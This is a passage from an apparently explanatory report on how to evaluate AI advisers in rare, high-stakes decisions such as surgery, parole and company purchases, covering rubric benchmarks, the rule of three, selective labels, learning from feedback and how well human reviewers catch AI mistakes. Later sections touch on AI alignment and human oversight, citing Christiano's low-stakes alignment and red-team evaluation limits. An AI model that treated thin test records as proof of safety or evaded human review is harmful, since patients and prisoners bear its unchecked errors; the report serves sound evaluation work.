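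A designer can create as many simulated cases as needed, all with known answers, but they contain only the relationships that the designer thought of. If sellers in a simulated market never hide debts, 3,000 correct decisions there are no evidence that an AI adviser would notice a hidden debt in a real purchase. Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. An adviser that changes its advice when the designer rewords a simulated case has a fault that would also matter in real cases.

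Published teaching cases are real cases selected by editors. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared a radiology teaching collection with ordinary clinical cases. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the ordinary ones. In the teaching collection, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones, the opposite of what we would expect given how few examples of rare diseases exist. Editors presumably prefer rare cases with clear, memorable signs, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of those cases.

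For legal and financial advice, the main substitute is a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their work, such as whether to go to court or to arbitration. For each question, the writer set 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria with weights from −10 to +10. An answer may gain 10 points for including an essential legal argument and lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An AI model then checks each answer against the list.

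When PRBench launched in 2025, the best models scored about 50 out of 100 in both law and finance. By December 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *PRBench Legal* leaderboard had risen to 61, and Scale Labs lists a top finance score of 59.5. A model could lose points for leaving out risks even if it recommended the correct course, or collect most of the points while recommending the wrong one, so a score of about 60 does not mean that the advice was right 60% of the time.

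Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Deciding whether an answer met them was harder. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), two experts scored 0.59 with each other, and the AI judge scored 0.60 with the experts. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a second professional, which makes rubrics practical for grading long answers. Rubric scores still don't measure results, since nobody knows whether a client who went to court would have done better in arbitration.

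Some rubrics reward caution directly. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, an agent loses credit for guaranteeing investment returns or for taking decisions beyond its professional role. These rules are sensible for an assistant, but following them does not show whether an agent would make good decisions. Rubrics also take a lot of expert time. The *FinEvo-Bench* experts needed about 1,200 hours for 20 sets of six tasks, or ten hours a task. A survey of such tests, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), mentions one in which the experts could not use any language model, which helps keep AI opinions out of the standard by which people judge AI.

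### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a hospital decides 40 cases a year, and that in five years an AI adviser has made no mistakes in any of the 200. How high could its true error rate still be? If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

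(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If an AI adviser makes no errors in *n* test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 200 error-free cases, the limit is 1.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with no complications. Drug regulators use it for side effects that a trial did not find, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

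Stricter limits take much longer to test. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 cases without an error, or about seven and a half years at this hospital. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, or 75 years. A single error in 200 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 2.35%.

A test that requires a perfect record will also reject many good advisers. An adviser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. The hospital could permit a few errors, but it would then need more cases to rule out a 1% error rate.

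People easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate. If surgeons are known to be wrong in 1% of cases, a hospital that enters the upper bound of 1.5% as the AI adviser's error rate will prefer the surgeons merely because the AI has had less testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when the bound is used in a later decision, and conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A candid estimate requires a belief about the error rate before the first case. If the hospital begins by treating all error rates as equally likely, 200 cases without an error bring its estimate to about 0.5%. Another standard neutral starting point gives 0.25%. Both are defensible, but the difference could change an expected-loss calculation, so it is better to base the starting point on real evidence,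 such as the adviser's results on similar but more common operations.

### How far a clean record should change minds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for combining a clean record with earlier beliefs. It compares a higher error rate that the hospital fears, *h*, with a lower one that it would accept, *a*:

new odds of *h* = old odds of *h* × [(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *a*)]ⁿ

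The table applies it to the hospital's 200 clean cases, starting from even odds.

| Feared rate against acceptable rate | Odds of the feared rate multiplied by | Probability of the feared rate falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 2% against 1% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.90 | 47.5% |

Five years of cases provide a good deal of evidence about the error rate in the first row and almost none in the last. When mistakes are very rare, even a poor adviser will usually have a clean record. One mistake in the 200 cases would then be more informative than none, and in the last row it would multiply the odds of the feared rate by 1.8. In the first row, one mistake would still be good news, because the hospital would expect four at an error rate of 2%.

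How far the odds must fall depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly trusting the AI adviser is *L* times as bad as wrongly delaying its use, Kaur's rule is to wait until the clean record has multiplied the odds by 1 ÷ (*L* × starting odds) or less. With *L* at 100 and even starting odds, the multiplier must be at most 0.01. For a feared rate of 1% and an acceptable one of 0.5%, that takes 915 clean cases, or about 23 years at the hospital. If other evidence had already brought the odds down to one in ten, 458 cases would be enough. Good evidence from elsewhere can therefore replace about eleven years of waiting, as long as it applies to this operation.

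Harder tests can also save time. The same formula works if *h* and *a* stand for the chances that a poor and a good adviser fail a particular test. If a poor adviser fails nine times in ten and a good one once in ten, a single pass divides the odds that the adviser is poor by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean cases do in the last row of the table. A test that both would fail equally often can't help tell them apart, however difficult it looks. Ten tricky cases that a surgeon makes up from experience are therefore not enough until someone has tried them on advisers known to be good and bad.

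### Comparing the AI with the human

An organisation choosing between a human and an AI can't tell which is better just from a low error rate for one of them. For yes-or-no questions, as in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, it can learn which is better only from the cases in which the two disagree.

Suppose the AI and the surgeons disagree in 10% of the hospital's 40 yearly cases, and the AI is right in three quarters of those disagreements. Its accuracy is then five percentage points higher than the surgeons', which is a large gap. Trials are conventionally designed for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. That would take about 29 disagreements, or about seven years at four a year. If the AI were right in only 60% of disagreements, the hospital would need about 194, which would take nearly 50 years.

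The surgeons would have to record each decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, because otherwise they would sometimes follow its advice and hide a disagreement. The hospital would also have to find out who was right, but it often can't learn what would have happened under the option it did not choose. The comparison takes even longer because some errors do more harm than others. An AI adviser that is right in most disagreements about needless operations but wrong in most disagreements about missed cancers could have a higher expected loss than the surgeons, and the hospital must count the two kinds separately to find this out.

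The choice between the human and the AI does not have to wait for a conventional trial to finish. Cases still have to be decided in the meantime, and the 5% significance standard favours whoever already decides them. Suppose that after three years the AI has been right in nine of its 12 disagreements with the human. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the AI would occur 7% of the time, so the trial has not met the standard. But someone who began by treating all success rates as equally likely would now put the probability that the AI is better at about 95%. That is a good reason to switch if wrongly switching would do as much harm as wrongly not switching, and either arrangement is easy to reverse.

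The human's record is just as thin. A surgeon who has removed forty rare tumours without a death can claim only that the death rate is below about 7%. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* describes Ellenville Regional Hospital in New York, where two of 42 pneumonia patients died in 2013. Adjusted for how ill its patients were, the hospital's death rate was 2.31 times the state's. This could be chance, because a hospital with an ordinary death rate for such patients would lose two or more of them in 21% of years. With ten times as many patients and deaths, the probability of a result at least this bad would be 0.06%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

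Few people ask a surgeon for 299 clean cases before the first rare operation. They reasonably rely on the surgeon's training, examinations and results in more common operations. An AI adviser's results on other tasks are the same sort of indirect evidence. A hospital that accepts such evidence for the surgeon but not for the AI needs a reason to think that skill carries over better in humans. MINT's collapse on unfamiliar diseases is one such reason in that model's case, but the hospital would still have to check whether another model has the same weakness.

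### Pooling cases across institutions

Pooling cases across hospitals saves more time than most other measures. Ten hospitals with 40 cases each would together have 40 disagreements a year, compared with four at a single hospital, and could reach 29 in about nine months. The 200 hospitals with 3,000 operations a year could in principle rule out a 0.1% error rate in one year.

Patients at one hospital resemble each other, however. They see the same staff, pass through the same scanners and have records in the same format, so an AI adviser that misreads one record may misread the next. Kaur gives the standard correction for this *clustering*:

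effective cases = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of cases per hospital and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a hospital are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 15 cases per hospital and *ρ* at 0.1, the 3,000 operations count as only 1,250. Each further year at the same hospitals adds less to this effective total, which can never pass 2,000 (200 hospitals ÷ 0.1) and so never reaches the 2,995 needed. Adding hospitals raises that limit. The correction is only approximate for a record without errors, but it gives a good reason to recruit another hospital before extending the study by another year.

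Pooling cases across hospitals works better for testing an AI adviser than for testing a surgeon. If every hospital uses the same version of the AI, all the cases test the same adviser. A pooled record for surgeons describes an average surgeon, so a hospital with an exceptionally good one could make worse decisions by relying on it. The hospital's own cases are too few to prove that its surgeon is exceptional, so it has to weigh the pooled average against a local record that may mostly reflect luck.

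For the rarest cases, even the world's collected records may be too few. Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying a system as 80% accurate on the tenth of cases in which it is most confident would require about 26,600 patients with the rarer diseases. The public collection they used has 4,780. Investment funds face a different obstacle, since they have little reason to tell competitors which purchases went wrong.

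### Why a test record may not carry over

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix of test cases can matter. In its example, an AI system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With Germany's ratio of dogs to cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have corrected the total by weighting the results for cats and dogs according to that ratio.

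A hospital can do the same with common and rare tumours if it knows how often each occurs and has tested enough of both, but it cannot reweight a kind of case that the test left out. Kaur points out that a clean test places no limit on errors in real use unless something links the two sets of cases. An adviser might fail on patients who are common in the clinic but were absent from the test.

Some of these differences are predictable. Jiang and colleagues used descriptions that curators had prepared after the diagnosis, when they could record everything relevant. A patient on a first visit may have only one or two findings on file. The sample included 217 patients with so few findings, and the rule for selecting the lookup program's most trustworthy answers never selected an answer for any of them, although the program was nearly as accurate for them as for patients with eight to eleven findings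 (19.4% against 24.0%). The system would therefore perform best at a specialist centre with full records and would almost never give a confident answer to a general practitioner, who most needs help.

Testing an AI adviser on past cases can also make it look more accurate than it is, because its training data may already include the outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues found possible leakage of this kind in 18 of the 19 results they combined, and no study had followed new patients forward in time. Tests of investment advice on past markets have the same weakness. The safest remedy is to record the AI's answers on new cases before anyone knows the outcomes, but this again means a long wait for results.

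AI advisers also change during that wait. On PRBench's legal questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3 and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1 at the same reasoning setting, so a newer version does not always keep the skills of the old one. A hospital seven years into a comparison would probably be testing a model nobody would still choose. The hospital could keep the old version and give up any improvements, or switch and treat the old record as indirect evidence about the new one. Saving every past case in a form a new version can answer makes switching easier, as long as the developer has not trained on those cases.

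### Failure rates set by law

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that the law should set a numerical limit on how often a high-risk AI system may fail. The EU's AI Act requires such systems to be accurate and robust but sets no maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first choose an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A tester would then sample the system's behaviour and certify it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. Developers would need a new certificate after any major update.

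An authority could set a maximum failure rate for AI advisers, as in aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. This is attractive because the authority would have to decide openly how much failure is acceptable, before anyone knows which system will pass. Engineers would no longer make that decision by choosing a threshold that few people outside the company ever see.

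The proposal fits rare decisions less well. The rule of three, which simply counts failures, would require about three billion hours without a failure to support the aviation limit. Levy and Perl's method avoids this by making small changes to an input, such as adding glare to a camera image, and using the spread of the system's confidence scores to estimate how often its answer would change. The formal guarantee requires those scores to be normally distributed, and they often are not when the test adds typing errors to a language model's input. The method also starts from cases that the system already gets right. A certificate would therefore show that correct advice on a tumour stays correct when the scan is blurred or the record reworded, but not how often the advice is wrong to begin with.

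A legislature could instead limit the rate of wrong advice, but the limit would have to be testable. At 40 cases a year, any AI adviser would need 75 years to show that it met a 0.1% limit, and would be barred until then. No surgeon or parole board could show that they met that limit either, so the law would in effect give the decision to humans without comparing them with AI advisers. A 1% limit, applied to humans as well and tested on pooled cases, would allow a comparison within a few years.

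## Learning from outcomes that are late, noisy or never seen

A test measures an AI adviser's performance only at the time of the test. In the years that follow, the adviser and the human can both improve by learning from the results of their decisions, and the human can learn when to trust the advice. How much they learn depends on which results they see and how soon. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, while a surgeon may wait five years to find out whether a tumour has come back. Some outcomes are never observed.

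### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly tied to the judgment it concerns, and *wicked* if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor known for recognising typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and was always right because the doctor's unwashed hands were spreading the disease. The doctor got plenty of feedback, but all of it supported a false belief.

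*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) traces such errors to a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases to which they apply the lesson. A parole board could face several mismatches at once. It has no parole outcomes for the prisoners it refused, and the prison population may have changed since its earlier decisions. If the board gives more help with housing and work to the prisoners it trusts, their success will partly reflect that help. Seeing more cases eventually solves the problem if past and future cases differ only by chance, but it may just make the board more confident in a mistake if they differ systematically.

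Delay and noise make it harder for people to learn from outcomes than for statistical models. A surgeon who hears of a recurrence five years after an operation has forgotten much of what led to the decision, but a model can use a five-year-old outcome as easily as a recent one, as long as someone recorded it and treatment has not changed. One patient's death is weak evidence about whether operating was the right choice, but a model can average over thousands of patients. Outcomes that nobody sees are a problem for both people and models.

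People who get late results may also correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command one side in a naval battle game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the next. They changed their play more after a bad game than after a good one, but often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser. The experiment was small and used a game, but it is even harder for a hospital to work out what went wrong when a patient dies after an AI's diagnosis, a surgeon's decision to operate and three weeks of nursing.

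### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgments usually work. The two psychologists expected to disagree about intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must have *validity*, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had plenty of practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

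Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, and they had seen enough sick babies to learn the signs. Traders who pick shares fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed that price.

An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

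Skill also varies within a profession. The psychologist James Shanteau listed groups whose experienced members judge well, such as test pilots and accountants, and groups whose experienced members judge badly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Physicians appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm.

The surgeon in the tumour case probably has expertise of this kind. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel sees the blood at once, so years of operating can teach a reliable feel for tissue. Decisions about whether to operate on a rare tumour produce few results, and those come late, so the same surgeon's intuition about them deserves much less trust, even if it feels just as certain.

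A parole board works with weak cues and slow feedback, so there is little reason to trust its intuition. According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms have one of their clearest advantages over people when cues are weak, because they can detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. However, an algorithm needs a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Parole provides the similar cases and, for the prisoners the board releases, a measurable outcome.

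Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, argues that managers learn poorly from buying companies because it is hard to tell how well a purchase has turned out, let alone why. In a sample of US bank mergers, managers who took more credit for success in earlier purchases tended to do worse in the next one. This pattern was stronger among managers with more experience, but weaker where their experience was more varied and where they had systematically written down what they knew. An investment committee should therefore be slow to treat its experience as a reason to overrule an AI adviser. But if the AI has learned from the same few purchases with unclear results, the limits of the committee's experience are not enough reason to give the AI the final say.

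### Outcomes that the decision hides

Data have *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for the option someone chose. Suppose a parole board rules on 1,000 prisoners whose recorded facts are alike. It releases 600, of whom 60 commit a serious crime, and holds the other 400. A board that can spot danger in an interview could produce this record, but so could a board that is guessing.

| | Prisoners | Serious crimes on record | Crimes if all were free: board spots danger | Crimes if all were free: board is guessing |
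|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Held | 400 | Unknown | 120 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | Unknown | 180 | 100 |

An AI adviser that learns from the 600 known outcomes will give all these prisoners a 10% risk. That is correct if the board was guessing. If the board can spot danger, the risk is 30% among the prisoners it held, and the true average is 18%. Nobody can see this error while the board has the final say. If the AI then takes over and releases everyone whose predicted risk is below 15%, it will release all 1,000, and they will commit 180 serious crimes instead of the 100 it predicted.

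The same gap makes it hard to assess the board. Its visible failure rate is 10% in both columns, so nobody can tell from the record whether holding 400 people prevented 120 crimes or 40. In the second column, the board kept 360 harmless people in prison and was no better than random selection at choosing whom to hold.

The board's own decisions remove the outcomes that a risk assessment has to predict, so more data of the same kind would not help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this problem with the example of bail. Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving extra weight to similar observed cases. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such corrections often fail here even if the experts have no hidden information. For example, if a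 board never releases prisoners with a certain history, there are no similar released prisoners to weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if their agreement reflects knowledge, but risky if they share a prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that an algorithm trained on the outcomes of selected cases does not necessarily inherit the selectors' bias. An algorithm typically does inherit it if developers train it to predict the human decision, or if they assume a bad outcome for everyone the human turned down. If developers counted all 400 held prisoners as future criminals, the AI would estimate the risk at 46% (460 of 1,000), which is far too high whichever board made the decisions.

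Selective labels also distort comparisons between the human and the AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. The company could check the AI's warnings against repayments where the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but it had no repayments to check where the AI was more lenient, because those loans were never made.

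Suppose a more thorough AI system, which also reads the prison staff's notes, would have held 100 of the 600 prisoners that the board released, and that 30 of those 100 committed serious crimes. Suppose it would also have released 150 of the prisoners that the board held. If 10% of those 150 would have committed serious crimes, the AI's releases would have led to 45 such crimes in total, compared with the board's 60. If 30% would have, the total would have been 75. This leaves open whether the AI's decisions were better than the board's, because the board held those 150 prisoners, so nobody knows how many would have committed crimes if released.

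A randomised trial can recover part of the information lost when outcomes are never seen. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a human always decides, but receives AI advice only in a random half of cases. Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners in each half. Without advice, it releases 600, of whom 60 commit serious crimes. With advice, it releases 650, of whom 55 do. Random assignment gives both halves about the same number of dangerous prisoners, so with advice the board has held about five more dangerous people and freed 55 more harmless ones (595 against 540). A gap of five crimes could easily be luck, so a real trial would need more cases, but researchers would not need to know how any held prisoner would have behaved.

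The trial measures only what the advice adds to a human's decisions. For an AI that decides alone, it can give only a range for the error rate, and that range widens the more often the AI would release people whom the board holds. An organisation can therefore find out whether AI advice helps long before it knows whether the AI should have the final say.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, diagnosis, lending and auditing. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can learn whether it would have spread. The investment committee can learn slightly more, because it can follow the companies it turned down, but it cannot see how they would have done under its ownership.

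### Whether feedback teaches people when to trust an AI

People who work with an AI adviser need to learn how good it is and when it fails. Practice alone does not seem to teach them this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI recommendations over repeated rounds but never heard whether they were right, and found no overall sign of learning.

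Most studies of human-AI teams give participants little chance to learn from the results of their decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the results of their decisions. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions with no practice beforehand.

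The reanalysis measures *synergy*, the team's performance minus that of its better member alone. Synergy is expressed in Hedges' *g*, where 1 is a difference of one standard deviation. Under the statistical model, each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average.

| Studies | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
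| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and a person who never sees the outcomes can't learn which explanations to believe. That would explain the third row, the most certain result in the table. The last row is much less certain, since it comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. The difference between the last two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

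These are also correlations. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more suitable AI systems. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 analyses, but only an experiment that varies the feedback can show that it causes the improvement.

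In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

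The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, with an average of 69.5 for the group with the favourable label and 51 for the other. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 − 20).

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was now 0. The physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for the favoured group and 47.2 for the other, wrongly believing that the drug worked and that the label was useful.

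This feedback was prompt and accurate, but each physician saw it only for the option they chose. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 favoured patients and left three untreated, far too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The physicians' choices also made the label look right, because more of the favoured patients got a drug that worked. With those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 favoured patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others.

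A shortage of comparisons can't fully explain why physicians overrated the drug. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label and left 19 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, which was evidence that the drug did nothing, yet the physicians still rated it at 47. In both experiments, the rating for the favoured group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have noticed how often patients recovered with the drug and neglected how often they recovered without it.

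Vinas and colleagues discuss a more charitable reading, that the physicians sensibly deferred to a system they assumed someone had validated. Medical training teaches doctors to follow tested protocols, and 60 patients are few compared with the data behind a good protocol. But nobody had told the physicians this system was good, and in a real clinic their deference would have kept a working drug from patients who needed it.

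The two sets of findings are compatible if the kind of feedback matters. Berger and colleagues define outcome feedback as seeing the correct answer after each case, which participants can compare directly with the AI's answer. The physicians never saw whether a label was correct. They had to infer this from four recovery rates they kept in their heads, for treated and untreated patients under each label. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with decision-by-decision data and found that only people who had informative signals learned to follow an AI that outperformed them.

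Decisions about rare tumours, parole and company purchases resemble the physicians' task more than a quiz with an answer key. A surgeon is unlikely to learn when the AI adviser is wrong if the hospital only reports each patient's outcome. The hospital would do better to have a statistician compare outcomes, including those of patients who did not have the operation.

### How many decisions the learning takes

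Even with perfect feedback, learning when to trust an AI takes many decisions. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), a person repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision after noting his or her own confidence and the AI's. The best rule gives an answer for every combination of the two. The person's *regret* is the total expected loss from not having followed that rule from the start. In the hardest cases, regret after *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to

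√(*H* × *B* × *T*)

where *H* is the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes and *B* is the number the AI reports. Dividing by *T* gives an average loss per decision proportional to √(*H* × *B* ÷ *T*). Halving that average therefore takes four times as many decisions, and doubling the number of levels on either side doubles the number of decisions needed for the same average.

Four human confidence levels and ten AI confidence levels make 40 combinations. At a hospital with 40 cases a year, each combination would come up about once a year on average, so a surgeon's career could be too short to learn what to do when the surgeon is "fairly sure" and the AI's confidence is 80%. The formula leaves out a constant and describes the worst case, so it can't give an exact number of years.

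Learning is faster if the predicted event never becomes less likely as the person's or the AI's confidence rises. The person then needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I am unsure, operate if the AI's figure is above 60%". This leaves four cut-offs to learn instead of 40 separate answers, and the number of AI confidence levels no longer affects the bound. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on eight datasets from two experiments with human participants. In seven of them, an algorithm that assumed such cut-offs had lower regret than one that learned every combination separately, although the assumption did not hold perfectly in the data.

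Their analysis assumes that the person always sees the correct answer, whichever option they chose, and that the AI stays the same. Neither assumption holds for a parole board if it never learns whether the prisoners it kept in prison would have reoffended, and its supplier updates the AI every few months.

Replaying old cases would avoid years of waiting for feedback and create something closer to a kind environment. A surgeon could work through 100 past tumours in a few days, deciding on each before seeing the AI's advice and then the outcome. Hogarth and colleagues report that after experiencing simulated outcomes one by one, people judged probabilities quite accurately on problems they usually get wrong. The hospital would need cases the AI had not trained on, and the replay would still lack the outcomes of options nobody chose.

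### When learning from mistakes comes too late

Learning from mistakes also means that someone suffers their consequences. *Low stakes alignment*, a post by the researcher Paul Christiano, divides AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, according to how serious those consequences are. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a long period counts. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions that come up. When new kinds of case appear, the system will make mistakes for a while and then adapt, and the mistakes will do little harm in total.

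Christiano states the goal as a limit on the total loss, compared with a system that is fully aligned. Over *T* decisions, the loss should stay within a constant multiple of

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The guarantee is useful only if *ρ* × *k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

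Suppose an AI chooses advertisements, each bad choice costs at most one cent, and developers retrain it after every 10,000 choices. Its mistakes can cost at most $100 before each retraining. Now suppose a pension fund uses an AI adviser to buy a company every three years, needs nine years to judge each purchase, and can lose 10% of its assets on each one. It will make three purchases, putting 30% of its assets at risk, before it can learn from the first. Even if the fund then retrains the adviser well, it may already have lost too much to pay its pensioners.

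Lowering *ρ* or *k* can move a decision towards the low-stakes side. The fund could start by buying smaller shares of companies, or judge purchases partly on early signs such as whether large customers stay. These signs are useful only if they predict the final result, and for rare purchases the fund may have little evidence that they do.

Low stakes also make it acceptable to experiment. Christiano's definition assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random to explore, which would reveal some of the outcomes that selective labels hide. An advertiser can show a random advertisement, but a parole board cannot release people at random to see who turns violent. If the board retrains its AI adviser only on the failures it sees, each grave crime will make the adviser stricter, and nothing will correct its wrongful refusals because the board never sees them. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar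 pattern in people, the "hot stove" effect, in which one bad experience makes someone avoid an option and so never discover that it is usually safe.

For Christiano, the other half of the problem is handling catastrophes, which he says is harder even to define. Many low-stakes decisions can also add up to serious harm if people do not understand what the AI is doing. But when a single decision can do that harm, retraining the AI afterwards protects only later patients or victims. To protect the first one, someone has to catch the error before the decision takes effect.

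## How well human reviewers catch AI mistakes

A veto is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough of the AI adviser's mistakes without rejecting too much good advice. Many experiments have tested how well people do this.

### Skill and readiness to override

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, describes a reviewer with two numbers. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells wrong advice from right. The *criterion* (c) measures how much evidence of a mistake the reviewer wants before overriding. If *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides and *F* is the share of right ones, then

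d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2%. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides right and wrong advice equally often, and a high c means a reluctance to override.

The table compares the reviewer in the first veto example with two others, for an AI adviser that is wrong in 2% of cases.

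| Reviewer | d′ | c | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the veto example | 2.05 | 1.03 | 50% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Equally skilled, readier to override | 2.05 | 0 | 85% | 15% | 15.2 |
| Less skilled, equally reluctant | 1.00 | 1.03 | 30% | 6% | 7.6 |

The reviewer who is readier to challenge the AI would look the most vigilant in a test that counted only caught errors, but would leave the hospital with five times as many errors as the reviewer from the veto example. Telling surgeons to challenge the AI more often changes their criterion, but raising their sensitivity requires better evidence or better judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that reviewers need signs of trouble they can see in time, as well as the attention, motivation and training to notice them. For example,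 a surgeon who sees the recommendation but not the scan can't tell that the AI misread it.

AI advice can shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. The criterion did not change significantly for people who had only the tools.

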